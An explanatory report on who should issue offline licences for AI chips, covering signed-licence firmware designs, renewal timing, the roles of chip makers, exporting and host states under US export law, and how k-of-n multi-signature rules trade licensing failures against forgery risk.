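# Who would license AI chips: national and international authority over offline licensing, and shared control of chip supply

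## How a chip licence works and what power it gives its issuer

Offline licensing is a proposed way to control AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, after their maker has sold them. A chip built for it works only while it holds a valid chip licence, a small, digitally signed file that permits that one chip to do a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until its owner obtains another licence. The issuer can therefore disable a chip almost anywhere in the world by declining to renew its licence.

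Offline licensing grew out of American export policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, asked for technical proposals to support them. Two reports published in January 2024 described offline licensing, one from RAND, an American research institute, and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Later writers have proposed uses well beyond preventing smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the mechanism as a pause button with which governments or an international body could halt large-scale AI development. Off-switches built into chips still need further research and development, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

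Most of the writing on chip licences concerns engineering rather than who should issue them. The candidates are the chip maker, the government that controls the export, the government on whose territory the chip runs, or several states acting together.

### The licence and the chip's checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a detailed design for existing chips. The design is meant to be the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver as an update to firmware, the built-in software that starts and supervises a chip.

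A licence in this design is a short file containing one chip's identification number, the licence's own serial number, and a work allowance. Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can already count them and they track running time closely. The issuer then digitally signs the file.

The issuer generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the signing key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a licence, it uses the signing key and the licence's text to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text. The check fails if even one digit of the licence has changed, and if the signature method is sound, nobody without the signing key can in practice compute a signature that passes.

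The public key is stored in the chip's firmware, so the chip can check a licence's signature by itself. Each time it starts up, the chip searches its memory for a licence that has the chip's identification number, a serial number higher than any it has used before, a sensible allowance (a negative one fails) and a valid signature. If it finds none, it reports an error, requests a licence and does no computing. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and searches for the next licence.

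Each entry in the licence prevents a form of cheating. Without the identification number, an owner could load one licence onto thousands of chips, and without the serial number, they could reuse one licence to run a chip for ever. The owner must not be able to erase the record of used serial numbers, so Petrie would store it in the chip's one-time fuses, where existing chips may have room for only tens or hundreds of numbers. This limited memory substantially affects the issuer's power, as the arithmetic below shows.

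Clock cycles are only one possible unit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists arithmetic operations, energy, and data moved to and from memory, among other units. Clock cycles are counted the same way whether the chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so the issuer can only turn the whole chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective variant, in which a chip would need a licence only for particular actions, such as a very large training run. This variant requires an extra processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing, that can recognise such a run. Nobody has yet built this hardware to the necessary standard. The paper calls the processor and casing together a flexHEG, short for flexible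 hardware-enabled guarantee.

Designs also differ in what happens when a licence runs out. Petrie's 2024 design stops the chip. RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, slows the chip to 1% of normal performance. A flexHEG could fall back on a baseline allowance, an amount or kind of computation that the chip always permits.

### Why withholding works where a command would fail

Petrie and colleagues conclude that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. A stop command sent over the internet would be simpler, but the owner controls every cable through which it could arrive and can block it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, reasons in the same way about chips that are shielded, disconnected and in unknown places, and calls the remedy a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Blocking messages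 doesn't help the owner, because the chip halts unless it receives a fresh signature, which can only be made with the signing key.

This holds as long as the signature method is secure and the key stays secret. A mathematical weakness in the method would let outsiders make licences, so Petrie's 2025 design would put several methods on each chip, some resistant to quantum computers. A stolen key would also let outsiders make licences, which is one reason some designs have several authorities sign together.

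"Offline" means that the licensing doesn't need a permanent connection. The hardware checks its licence locally, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, and the owner renews it when a connection or a physical delivery is available. Some owners keep their chips off every network for security. Petrie suggests that they collect the chips' identification numbers and send them to the issuer through a web page or by email.

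The issuer learns little from this exchange except that a chip has used up its allowance, and it cannot see the owner's data or models. But it can treat owners differently. Petrie and colleagues contrast a licence with a general rule built into all chips, which would apply to every owner equally. A licence lets an authority respond to things that a chip cannot detect, such as a failed audit, but the same discretion would let it single out an owner for bad reasons.

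*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a case in which that selectivity helps. Suppose a government that has agreed to limits on AI reports that a batch of its chips has gone missing, and its rivals suspect that it has hidden them. If the issuer can show that those chips no longer receive licences, the rivals have less to fear. However, proving that nobody has issued a licence is harder than proving that one exists, which only requires producing it.

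The issuer can also set conditions for renewal. It could require the owner to state who is using the chip, where and for what. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) adds that a licence requirement could force owners to keep their chips' security software up to date. In an emergency, such as the discovery that a new AI system has very dangerous abilities, the issuer could withhold all renewals.

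### How long a refusal takes to bite

Petrie's specimen licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz, which is 1.7 billion cycles a second, uses that up in

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

Keeping the chip running for five years would take about 268 such licences. If its fuses had room to record only 100, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, which means an allowance of roughly 2.7 × 10^15 cycles. An issuer that grants a licence on Monday and changes its mind on Tuesday may then have to wait more than two weeks for the chip to stop. With room for 300 records, the wait would fall to about six days, and with room for 50 it would rise to more than five weeks.

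The wait can be longer in practice because, according to Petrie, a chip would ideally store several licences so that a late renewal does not interrupt its work. An owner with one fresh 18-day licence in use and four in reserve has about three months left. The issuer can limit such stockpiles by demanding an attestation, a signed report from the chip about its own state, which shows that the chip has used its earlier licences. Because licences are measured in cycles, a chip run at half speed also lasts twice as long on the same licence, though it does no more work. In the minimal design, however, switching a chip off forfeits the rest of its current licence, so each restart uses up one of the 100 records early, and the issuer would have to make licences longer to compensate.

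All of this follows from the limited memory of existing chips, and Petrie already offers an alternative that avoids it. The chip generates a request containing a random number each time it starts, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that request, so the chip needs no lasting record. Petrie's 2025 paper describes building the same exchange into thousands of small circuits spread across each chip, and one of its calculations assumes two licences a day for each circuit.

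Once the hardware permits licences that short, their duration is a policy choice. Short licences make a refusal take effect quickly, but they also expose the owner to failures unrelated to policy. Petrie therefore recommends making licences valid for long enough, for example days, to restore a broken connection or send licences by another route. Losing the signing key would be worse than losing the connection, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once they had used up their allowances.

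The length of a licence also partly explains why writers describe the power so differently. The CNAS working paper of December 2024 states that offline licensing does not imply a capacity for remote shutdown at will, and that its authors do not want one. Petrie and colleagues write that a licence requirement for general use is in effect a remote off-switch. An issuer that has granted a year-long licence cannot use it to stop the chip until the year ends, while one that renews every day has something very close to a shutdown button. A government deciding whether to buy such chips would first want to know how long each licence lasts.

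### Export licences and location checks

An export licence is a government's legal permission to ship goods abroad. O'Gara and colleagues call it unrelated to the chip licence, despite the similar name. The exporter needs the export licence before delivery, and it has no effect on what the chip does afterwards.

CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Once the chips had been shipped, no decision about export paperwork could stop them from working. Ansari observes that export controls rely on somebody being able to check where a chip goes after the sale and who uses it, but don't provide a way to check.

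Location verification would supply part of it. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. This is usually precise enough to establish the country, but not much more. If the Malaysian chips had been checked this way, their replies would have changed or stopped after the move. The chips would still have worked, because a location check doesn't disable a chip.

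A chip licence lets an issuer that learns of the move respond by refusing to renew. But a licence alone would have done little in this case. The shell company could have kept filing false applications from Malaysia and forwarding the licences to China, and the issuer would have had no reason to refuse. The CNAS working paper therefore calls for each licensing decision to be supported by location checks or similar evidence.

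The measures can also be combined. CNAS's earlier report suggests tying a chip licence to the terms of an export licence, so that a breach of the export terms leads to refusal of the chip licence. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that restrict their own operation unless they can confirm they are near an approved server. Whoever runs the servers then decides where the chips may work. If each chip identifies itself when it contacts a server, the operator can also disable a particular chip by not responding to it.

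### Commercial precedents

Chip makers have sold products that work similarly. Intel On Demand let buyers of certain Xeon server processors pay to switch on features already present in the silicon, through either a one-time activation or metered consumption. The procedure in Lenovo's server guide, *Enable Intel® On Demand*, is quite similar to Petrie's. The administrator reads the processor's identification number, downloads an activation key from a Lenovo website and installs it. In 2021 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than that restriction because the chip does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

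The precedents are weaker evidence that customers will tolerate licensing. RAND's report cited Intel's On Demand as a similar product, and Ansari still called it commercially viable in April 2026, but Intel appears to have abandoned it by then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, the company archived the project's code in November 2025, and its documentation and software support have also disappeared. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* describes an earlier Intel scheme that sold activation codes for extra memory and processing features, met a hostile reception and soon closed. According to the article, hardware buyers generally expect full use of a product from the day of sale.

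Even On Demand withheld only extra features, so a customer who never bought a key still owned a working processor. A lapsed chip licence, by contrast, can leave an entire data centre idle.

### The roles that the word "issuer" hides

So far "the issuer" has meant a single body that does everything. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates three components of an international AI agreement: the rules, the institutions that enforce them and the technical mechanisms. Offline licensing needs a finer division, because turning a policy into a halted chip involves at least six jobs, which different bodies could do. Petrie's 2024 proposal already splits them up.

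| Role | What it involves | Holder in Petrie's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Laying down who qualifies, how long licences last and what justifies a refusal | Left open |
| Deciding cases | Applying the rules to one owner's request | A regulator, not named |
| Holding the signing key | Producing the signature that the chip checks | The regulator, or several regulators |
| Delivering licences | Passing signed files to owners | Possibly the chip maker, from its existing servers |
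| Writing the firmware | Programming the check, the meter and the halt | The chip maker |
| Inspecting | Confirming that chips are where they should be and intact | The regulator, where possible |

Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest when denying a customer brings them bad publicity. Letting them deliver licences is safer, since they cannot alter a signed file without invalidating the signature. Delivery still gives them some power, because a licence that arrives a week after the old one expires has the same effect, for that week, as a refusal. Chip owners would therefore want a second way to receive their licences.

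Of these roles, the holder of the signing key has the strongest claim to authority over the chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, states that whoever holds the key is the governance authority, and that custody of the key is not just an implementation detail. This is right about how the chip behaves, because the chip checks only the signature. If the key holder refuses to sign a licence that a committee approved, the chip stops when its current allowance runs out, and if the key holder signs one that the committee rejected, the chip runs anyway. The claim is too strong in one respect, because the chip maker holds a separate firmware key and could use it to approve an update that removes the signature check.

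Every version of the mechanism depends on inspection, because an owner with enough skill and money may be able to alter a chip physically. Petrie concedes this for the firmware design, but judges that such attacks might require expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design mainly aims to protect against unauthorised use at that scale, meaning 10,000 chips or more. Purpose-built casings would help, but Aarne and Petrie still expect some inspections to be necessary. Ansari argues that chips should be required to show evidence of tampering, comparable to what international nuclear inspectors look for, rather than to resist it completely.

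Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone inspects the chips, and the state where a data centre is located can keep inspectors out. An outside issuer could respond by refusing further licences, but it would be using its only real sanction on a suspicion it could not check, and the chips might already be outside its control.

The published proposals assign these roles differently. In CNAS's January 2024 report, the manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence. Its December 2024 working paper raises the possibility that governments and companies must agree on each licence. Aarne and Petrie consider licences issued by the government of the place where the chip is used, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* assumes a central authority. O'Gara and colleagues list how licences should be issued as an open question and say it is mainly one for policy.

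## The case for and against a single issuer

As is typical of the early papers, CNAS's January 2024 report leaves open whether a manufacturer or a regulator should renew licences. According to O'Gara and colleagues, RAND's report of the same month divides the mechanism into licences, meters and means of slowing the chip. O'Gara and colleagues call whoever signs the licence a "license provider" and say that either national regulation or a company's own policy could authorise such a scheme. A company enforcing its terms of sale would refuse different customers from a government enforcing a security law, so the choice of issuer largely determines what a chip licence is for.

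### The chip maker

The argument for having the chip maker issue licenses is mostly practical. It already has the equipment, it has commercial reasons to run the scheme, and buyers abroad may find a company easier to accept than a foreign government.

The chip maker is better equipped than anyone else to deliver licences. In Petrie's design, it runs servers that could distribute them and keeps a record of every chip's public key, which it needs to check the chip's reports about itself. But that doesn't mean the maker should decide who gets licences, and Petrie would have it only deliver them. This arrangement also spares the regulator from maintaining much infrastructure.

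Makers also have commercial reasons to build the licensing mechanism. Some customers have bought Nvidia's gaming chips in large numbers to train AI models, against its terms of service, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a maker able to monitor its chips could keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate. Petrie adds that makers might win permission to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. But these are much weaker reasons to trust the maker with decisions to refuse a licence.

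Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. If Nvidia had been the issuer, it would have had to decide whether to switch off the chips of a customer that spent about $2.4 billion a year. Nvidia would have kept the money from past sales but could hardly have expected another order. It has also lobbied against export limits. In a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight an earlier bill that would have given American buyers priority, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

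Nvidia has since moved towards the government's position. It will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology for tracking chips' locations, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The announcement came days before that hearing, when a bill to make tracking compulsory was already before Congress, so it is better evidence of what political pressure can do than of how a company would license chips without it. A chip maker could also refuse too many renewals, since it profits when customers replace old chips and refusals would make them do so sooner.

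A company may be only slightly easier to accept as the issuer than a foreign government. In August 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Nvidia a letter requiring export licences for certain chips bound for China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. If BIS can give similar orders about renewing chip licences, an American issuer is independent only to the extent that the US government allows.

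### The exporting state

A government that controls exports already decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, so issuing chip licences can look like a small extension of its work. It can also require chips to have the licensing mechanism. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS make on-chip controls, including offline licensing, a condition of export, with extra time for controls that still need years of research. CNAS prefers to reward chipmakers that install the right features. Commerce could promise them not to extend export controls to new countries, or could relax its presumption against sales to lower-risk customers in China. For chips already abroad, Petrie suggests that owners who refuse the firmware update should lose their favourable treatment in future purchases, though this would only influence owners who expect to buy more American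 chips.

However, an official approves a shipment only once, while licences must be renewed repeatedly. With the 18-day licences of the earlier example, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about two million licences a year (100,000 × 365 ÷ 18). The workload is probably manageable, because software can sign that many files and officials would judge the owner rather than each chip. But the exporting state would keep power over computers abroad for as long as they run, and could cut them off in a dispute unrelated to AI by refusing to renew their licences. Fear of such a cut-off is a main reason buying states object.

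The remaining premise is that a government will judge security more honestly than a company. O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are more likely to pursue safety without being swayed by commercial incentives. The recent American record supports this only in part. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chips under an agreement that would give the United States 25 percent of sales revenue, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An issuer that earns money from approvals has a financial reason to grant them, which is a milder form of the chipmaker's conflict of interest.

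US agencies also sometimes disagree with each other. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Commerce, the lead department, did not support blacklisting Megaspeed, although four other agencies did. If the United States had been licensing Megaspeed's chips, whether they kept running might have depended on which department held the signing key.

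### The host state

The government of the country where a chip is used has legal authority over the user, which the other two candidates lack. It can inspect the data centre, demand records and prosecute an owner who lies on an application. Malaysia has begun to use this authority. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An issuer could compare the two figures, because a data centre that has secretly sent its chips elsewhere should use less electricity than its imports suggest.

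Other states gain little from this authority if the host doesn't exercise it. The United States counts Malaysia among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American officials reviewing exports to these countries will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A host that wants investment from data centres also has a reason to renew licences with little scrutiny.

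Host-state licensing would spare buyers from depending on a foreign government, but it would also give their own government a new means of control. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless use of hardware mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. A ruling party could let the licences of a critical news organisation's computing provider expire and blame an administrative error. The added danger is limited because a host state can already stop a chip by cutting off the electricity or sending the police, but licensing would make this easier and less visible. Holding the signing key mainly assures a host state that no foreign issuer can stop the chip by refusing a licence.

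That assurance is also why the arrangement fails for some purposes. A host state will enforce rules it wants enforced, such as a domestic ban on unregistered training runs, but it is unlikely to refuse licences to its own laboratories because other countries fear what they are building. China would have no reason to apply American export policy to chips on its territory. It has both approved and restricted imports of the disputed chips, as Lawfare notes, and would presumably license them to suit its own aims.

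The exporting state has the best claim to issue licenses if the aim is to stop chip smuggling, because it has a motive to refuse them and already runs the export controls. If the aim is to enforce a country's own AI laws, the host state has the best claim. The chip maker has the weakest claim to make licensing decisions for either purpose.

### What American law already allows

BIS controls exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* explains how it grants, suspends and revokes export licences. Revoking a licence cannot stop a chip that has already been delivered, but the United States claims some legal authority over how the chip is used, and that claim expanded in November 2026.

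Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of a chip's computing capacity, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume the exporter knew.

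The rule also applies after chips are delivered. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a data centre must obtain authorisation before it starts providing such access, so chips already installed abroad can need a new American permission when their use changes. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. These legal duties are backed by penalties. An operator that ignores them may lose future supply, but its existing chips will keep working.

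In December 2024 BIS added a less prominent rule that comes closer to the chip licence itself. It covers software keys, including those that renew a user's permission to operate hardware. Under the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transfer of access information* (2024), such a key needs the same authorisation as the hardware it unlocks, and an approval for the hardware also covers its keys. If the hardware needed no approval at first but the government later imposes a requirement, for example by adding the user to its list of restricted entities, every later key needs approval. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* therefore warns suppliers that a renewal may need authorisation even when the first key did not.

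A chip licence fits this description closely. If the rule applies, Commerce could stop some chips abroad by forbidding their American maker to send the next licence, without any new statute. That is an inference from the wording, and it has gaps:

- The rule exempts keys that unlock dormant functions in an item. The exemption seems to suit optional features like those Intel sold better than a chip that does nothing without a licence, but an owner could argue the point.
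- Where BIS has already approved the hardware, that approval covers later keys, so BIS would first have to suspend or revoke it, or have written suitable conditions into it.
- It is unclear whether the rule would reach a licence that a Malaysian regulator signed on its own computers.

Export law can also control a product more lightly while it lacks its key. Under BIS's guidance on encryption products, a product whose encryption needs an activation key does not fall under the main encryption control until somebody activates it. A similar approach to AI chips would let makers ship locked chips under lighter controls, with the main decision made when the licence is issued. The software-key rule doesn't go that far, since it applies the hardware's controls to the key but also keeps them on the hardware.

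None of these rules requires anyone to build chips that need licences. Commerce could try to require such chips as a condition of export, but export law gives it little authority over chips that American companies use at home. LawAI concludes that a full American system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, and the models built with it, would almost certainly need new legislation, though it lists partial substitutes. In a declared national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate transactions with foreigners, and the president could make some of them conditional on safety and security measures. The Defense Production Act lets the government allocate materials for national defence, which might in theory allow it to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its requirements. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the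 Cold War, and LawAI thinks it is unlikely to be used this way.

### A part for Congress

The Commerce Department can currently allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress. Its authority is contested even within the administration. Commerce issued the November rule but said publicly that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written it. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in the decision, modeled on its review of arms sales.

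The bill as introduced, US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), covers exports of advanced data-centre chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. At least 30 days before approving such an export, Commerce would have to send one House and one Senate committee the application, including the number of chips, the user and every licence condition. It would also have to certify that

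- "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the user does not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
- the export will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers;
- the export will not harm the American advantage in total installed computing power.

Congress could then block the export by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. This power is weak, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and the president's own administration would want the export. The delay and the disclosure may matter more, because they would let opponents in Congress contest the export publicly before the chips left.

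Other parts of the bill bind Commerce directly by cancelling existing licences for these exports and forbidding new ones until two weeks after the administration gives Congress a security strategy on chip access. The version that a House committee approved in January 2026 would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, describes the ban as writing President Trump's existing prohibition into law. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House later added provisions on Chinese use of American chips through data centres abroad. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act,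 which Congress had yet to pass.

All of this concerns export licences. If Commerce also signed chip licences, Congress would see the application for the first shipment under the bill as introduced, but not the renewals that would determine whether the chips kept working. A chip licence might still qualify as one of the mechanisms that Commerce must certify, since it gives the government a way to act when a user breaks the conditions. The bill could then create demand for offline licensing without specifying who should control it.

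### One chip, four countries

Suppose an American company designs a chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it, an Emirati firm owns it and a data centre in Malaysia runs it. Even if the chip never enters the United States, American export law can cover it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Under a Federal Register notice (2024), the export prohibition applies to such goods whenever they need a licence. Since November 2026, shipping these chips to Malaysia has required one. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company could install the same chip in the same building without the licence the Emirati firm would need. Under the AI Overwatch Act as introduced, Congress would be notified only if the Emirati firm had a parent company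 in a country on the bill's list, because neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates is on it.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 H100-class chips, with about 16 million units of processing performance in total, and starts renting them all to a Chinese AI company. It needs American authorisation to do so, but the chips will keep running if it doesn't ask for it.

If the chip maker is the issuer, renewal requests look the same after the customer changes as they did before. To notice the change, the maker would have to ask who is using the chips, which is against its commercial interest. It might ask anyway for fear of BIS, particularly if the software-key rule makes each renewal a separate export. The result would then depend on how strictly the US government enforces its rules through the company.

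If the United States signs the licences itself, it can let them lapse. But the evidence it needs to decide whether to renew them is in the Emirati firm's contracts and the Malaysian data centre's records, which American officials cannot inspect on their own authority. If they refuse renewal on a mistaken suspicion, the owner loses the use of its chips and any Malaysian customers lose their service, even though neither the Emirati nor the Malaysian government agreed to the decision.

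Malaysia could inspect the records, but unless its own law forbids renting to Chinese companies, it would have no legal ground for refusing a licence. It would also face outside pressure, since Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. So the United States would still influence the decision if Malaysia issued the licences, but by threatening later trade restrictions instead of stopping the chips at once.

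The firm might then move the chips home to the Emirates. American law treats this as a reexport, which needs a licence unless it involves only entities that the US government has already approved. The chips would still accept only licences signed with Malaysia's key, so Malaysia could go on granting or refusing licences for computers in Abu Dhabi that it could no longer inspect. Host-state licensing would have become licensing by a foreign government. Transferring the chips to an Emirati issuer would mean replacing the public key stored in each one, which in Petrie's design requires a firmware update signed by the American chip maker.

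The United Arab Emirates has no formal role under any of the three arrangements while the chips are in Malaysia. However, its courts have authority over the firm that owns the chips and could order it to end the Chinese contract. Petrie suggests joint signing for security, but it could also give the owner's government a say alongside the United States and Malaysia.

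## How many authorities must sign

If the United States, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates all held keys to the Emirati firm's chips, control would be multinational, but each government's power would depend on how many signatures the chips required. Requiring only one signature would make a shutdown hardest, because any of the three could keep the chips running and they would stop only if all three refused to sign. A shutdown would be easiest if the chips required all three signatures, since any one government could then stop them by refusing.

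Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of a set of governments, or require signatures from a majority or all of them. Ansari compares the majority and unanimous versions with two plans under which a training run starts only once every party has approved it, and finds that they all pursue a similar goal, framed somewhat differently. However, a government that can stop everyone's chips by itself has far more power than one that must first persuade half the other members.

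### The power to license and the power to block

Under a k-of-n rule, a licence is valid when at least k of n named authorities have signed it. The chip stores a public key for each authority. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for the check, written for firmware updates but just as usable for licences. The program ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and repeat signatures from the same authority. It checks the others against the stored public keys and accepts the file once it counts k valid signatures.

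Any k members can therefore license a chip. To stop one, a group has to be so large that the members outside it cannot reach k. If b members refuse, n − b are left, and licensing fails when n − b is less than k. The smallest group that can block is therefore

b = n − k + 1.

When k of n members must sign, Aarne and Petrie give the number of refusals needed to block a license as n − k, which is one too few. In a body of five that requires three signatures, if two members refuse, the other three can still license the chip.

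If k of n members must sign a chip's licence, any n − k + 1 members can stop the chip by refusing to sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each extra signature required makes an improper licence harder to obtain but reduces by one the number of members needed to shut a chip down.

Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-of-n arrangement as a protection against abuse, because disabling anyone's chips would then require a consensus among the major states. But the most permissive member would decide who gets a licence. Each member could also license its own chips, whatever the others think, so the arrangement suits states that distrust thieves and terrorists more than they distrust each other. In the earlier case of a government suspected of hiding its missing chips, rivals could not stop it by refusing to sign licences, because it could sign them itself.

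If every authority must sign (n-of-n), a government can restrain its rivals, but any rival can also switch off that government's chips for any reason. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda written years before the current proposals, points out that parties sharing control of a system must not shut down their parts so often that the system is no longer useful enough to share.

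Between these extremes, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. Petrie offers this as a defence against a stolen key, and adds that the choice is not purely technical because it depends on who is responsible for regulating chips. In a body of nine, six members would have to sign to license a chip, so any four could shut it down by refusing. In a body of five, two-thirds rounds up to four signatures, so any two governments could shut it down.

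### A body of five

Suppose five authorities hold keys, and each has a 5% chance of being unable to sign when a renewal is due, because of a cyberattack, a strike or a political crisis at home. Suppose each key also has a 1% chance of being stolen over some period. These rates are illustrative, and we assume for now that each authority's problems are independent of the others'.

If the chips require all five signatures, licensing succeeds only when all five authorities are available, so it fails with probability

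1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 22.6%.

If they require three, it fails only when at least three authorities are unavailable at once:

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12%.

The risk of forgery follows from the same formulas, except that a thief needs k keys.

| Signatures required | Members who can stop a chip | Chance that licensing fails | Chance that thieves can forge licences |
|---|---|---|---|
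| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.000005% |
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 0.00000001% |

On these numbers, three signatures look best. Requiring a fourth would reduce a risk of theft that is already about one in 100,000, but would make licensing fail roughly twenty times as often. Petrie's two-thirds threshold, which means four signatures in a body of five, would therefore be a poor choice if the only aim were to keep keys safe.

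A missed signature need not stop a chip at once. An owner with several unused 18-day licences, as in the earlier example, would hardly be affected if an authority were unavailable for a weekend. A permanently lost key is far more serious. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, had to void its election because of one (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted results, and the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and nobody could read the votes. The association decided to rerun the election with a two-of-three rule, which can survive one lost part but lets two trustees collude.

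Under n-of-n licensing, losing one signing key would permanently stop every chip once its allowance ran out, unless somebody could replace the list of public keys. Nobody could do that in Petrie's 2025 design, because the public keys are part of the circuit. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places, although each backup could be stolen. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only part of the stock.

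### Allies do not fail independently

The table assumes that each authority's absence or carelessness is independent of the others'. Allied governments share intelligence, buy from the same security suppliers and often coordinate their foreign policy, so when one refuses to sign, the others will tend to refuse too, and they may lose their keys at the same time.

Suppose three of the five members are such close allies that they always act together, with a 5% chance that all three are unavailable at once. The other two cannot supply three signatures, so a three-signature rule now fails 5% of the time, about 43 times as often as in the table. If the allies also store their keys in equipment from one supplier, and a single break-in has a 1% chance of exposing all three, the risk of forgery rises about a thousandfold, to 1%. The three allies can also license or block any chip, whatever the other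 two members decide.

Real alliances are looser than this, so the true figures would lie in between. But the example reverses the earlier judgement on Petrie's two-thirds. With four signatures required, licensing would fail 5.2% of the time, hardly more than with three. The allies would need at least one outsider's signature to license a chip. A thief who had all three allied keys would still need an outsider's, which reduces the risk of forgery to about 0.02%. The best value of k depends on who the members are and how closely they are tied, so a body that admits new members may have to choose it again.

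Members may also vote together because only one of them is well informed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses sharing control of the "start switch" for large training runs, notes that the holders of votes and vetoes need information to decide. A small state without its own inspectors or satellites would probably copy the decision of an ally that had them, so requiring its signature would not add an independent judgment.

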